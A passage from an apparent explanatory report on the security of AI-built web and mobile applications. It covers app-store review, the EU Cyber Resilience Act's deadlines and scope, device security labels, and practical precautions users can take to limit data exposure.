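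App-store review stops many bad apps. Apple told Which? that in 2024 it rejected, removed or prevented 374,000 apps for reasons such as spam, copying or possible fraud. But Lee cites a warning from the security company AVG that malicious Android apps still get through and can reach millions of downloads before Google removes them. Stores have even more trouble catching a missing access check on a legitimate app's server, because they receive the app but not the server's code.

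Many AI-built applications never go through an app store. Nearly all of those the audit team collected were web applications, which people can use in a browser. These usually have no store listing, and so no store review or privacy label.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and national labels

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. NCSC Ireland's official summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), says that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*.

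From that date, according to the law firm Matheson, manufacturers must assess whether a product meets the requirements, declare that it does and add the CE marking. The marking will be the Act's most visible sign for users. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, so the marking won't usually mean that an outsider tested the software. A CE marking on a product today doesn't show that it meets these requirements, because they don't yet apply.

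According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products placed on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from the later requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers older products too, but it depends on what the manufacturer knows. A manufacturer who never checks the database logs may not know that data was stolen, and so may have nothing to report.

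The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" that connect to a device or network. A phone app sold in the EU would normally count, including the parts of its server that the maker built for it. An ordinary website generally would not, because the Act's preamble excludes websites that don't support the functions of such a product. The Act also excludes free hobby projects with no commercial activity. A shop owner's vibe-coded ordering page is therefore unlikely to need the CE marking that the Act requires, so a missing mark would not be a warning sign.

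Many makers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) may not realise it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Greenbone sells vulnerability scanners, so it benefits from alarm about the Act, but it didn't run the survey.

National cybersecurity labels mostly cover devices. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme grades products such as routers and smart cameras, and the US Federal Communications Commission designed its Cyber Trust Mark for wireless consumer devices, so neither covers a small web application.

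### Precautions that need no diagnosis

Users shouldn't test a site's security by attacking it. Changing an invoice number to see whether someone else's invoice appears, editing requests to the database or guessing passwords can be a crime in many countries, even if the owner left the data unprotected. Such tests can also change or delete other people's records. Someone who comes across a stranger's data by accident should stop looking, avoid copying or sharing it, and tell the site's owner.

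Other precautions limit the damage from a breach, and users can take them without knowing whether the application has a flaw. If each site has its own password, stored in a password manager, a thief cannot use a leaked one elsewhere. Signing in through a Google or Apple account keeps the site from receiving a password. The user should still check what access the site requests, since a recipe planner might need her email address but does not need access to her messages.

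A user can limit what an application can leak by leaving optional fields empty, refusing permissions she doesn't need, and giving a separate email address to sites she is only trying out. She should be just as careful with uploaded documents and questions typed into a built-in chatbot, because the application may store both. If the application requires medical records or identity documents, withholding other details won't make it safe to use.

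A user can pay through a separate payment company so the shop doesn't receive her card number. If the shop sends her to that company's page, she should check the web address before typing anything, because a fake page can look identical. The shop will still have her name, address and order history.

Deleting unused accounts shortens the time in which data can leak. If an application has a 2% chance of leaking its records in any year, deleting an account after one year instead of five cuts its chance of being in a leak from about 10% to 2%. Some applications only hide a deleted account and keep the record, so it helps to remove uploaded files and replace personal details first. Old copies may survive in backups, which is another reason to provide as little data as possible at the start.
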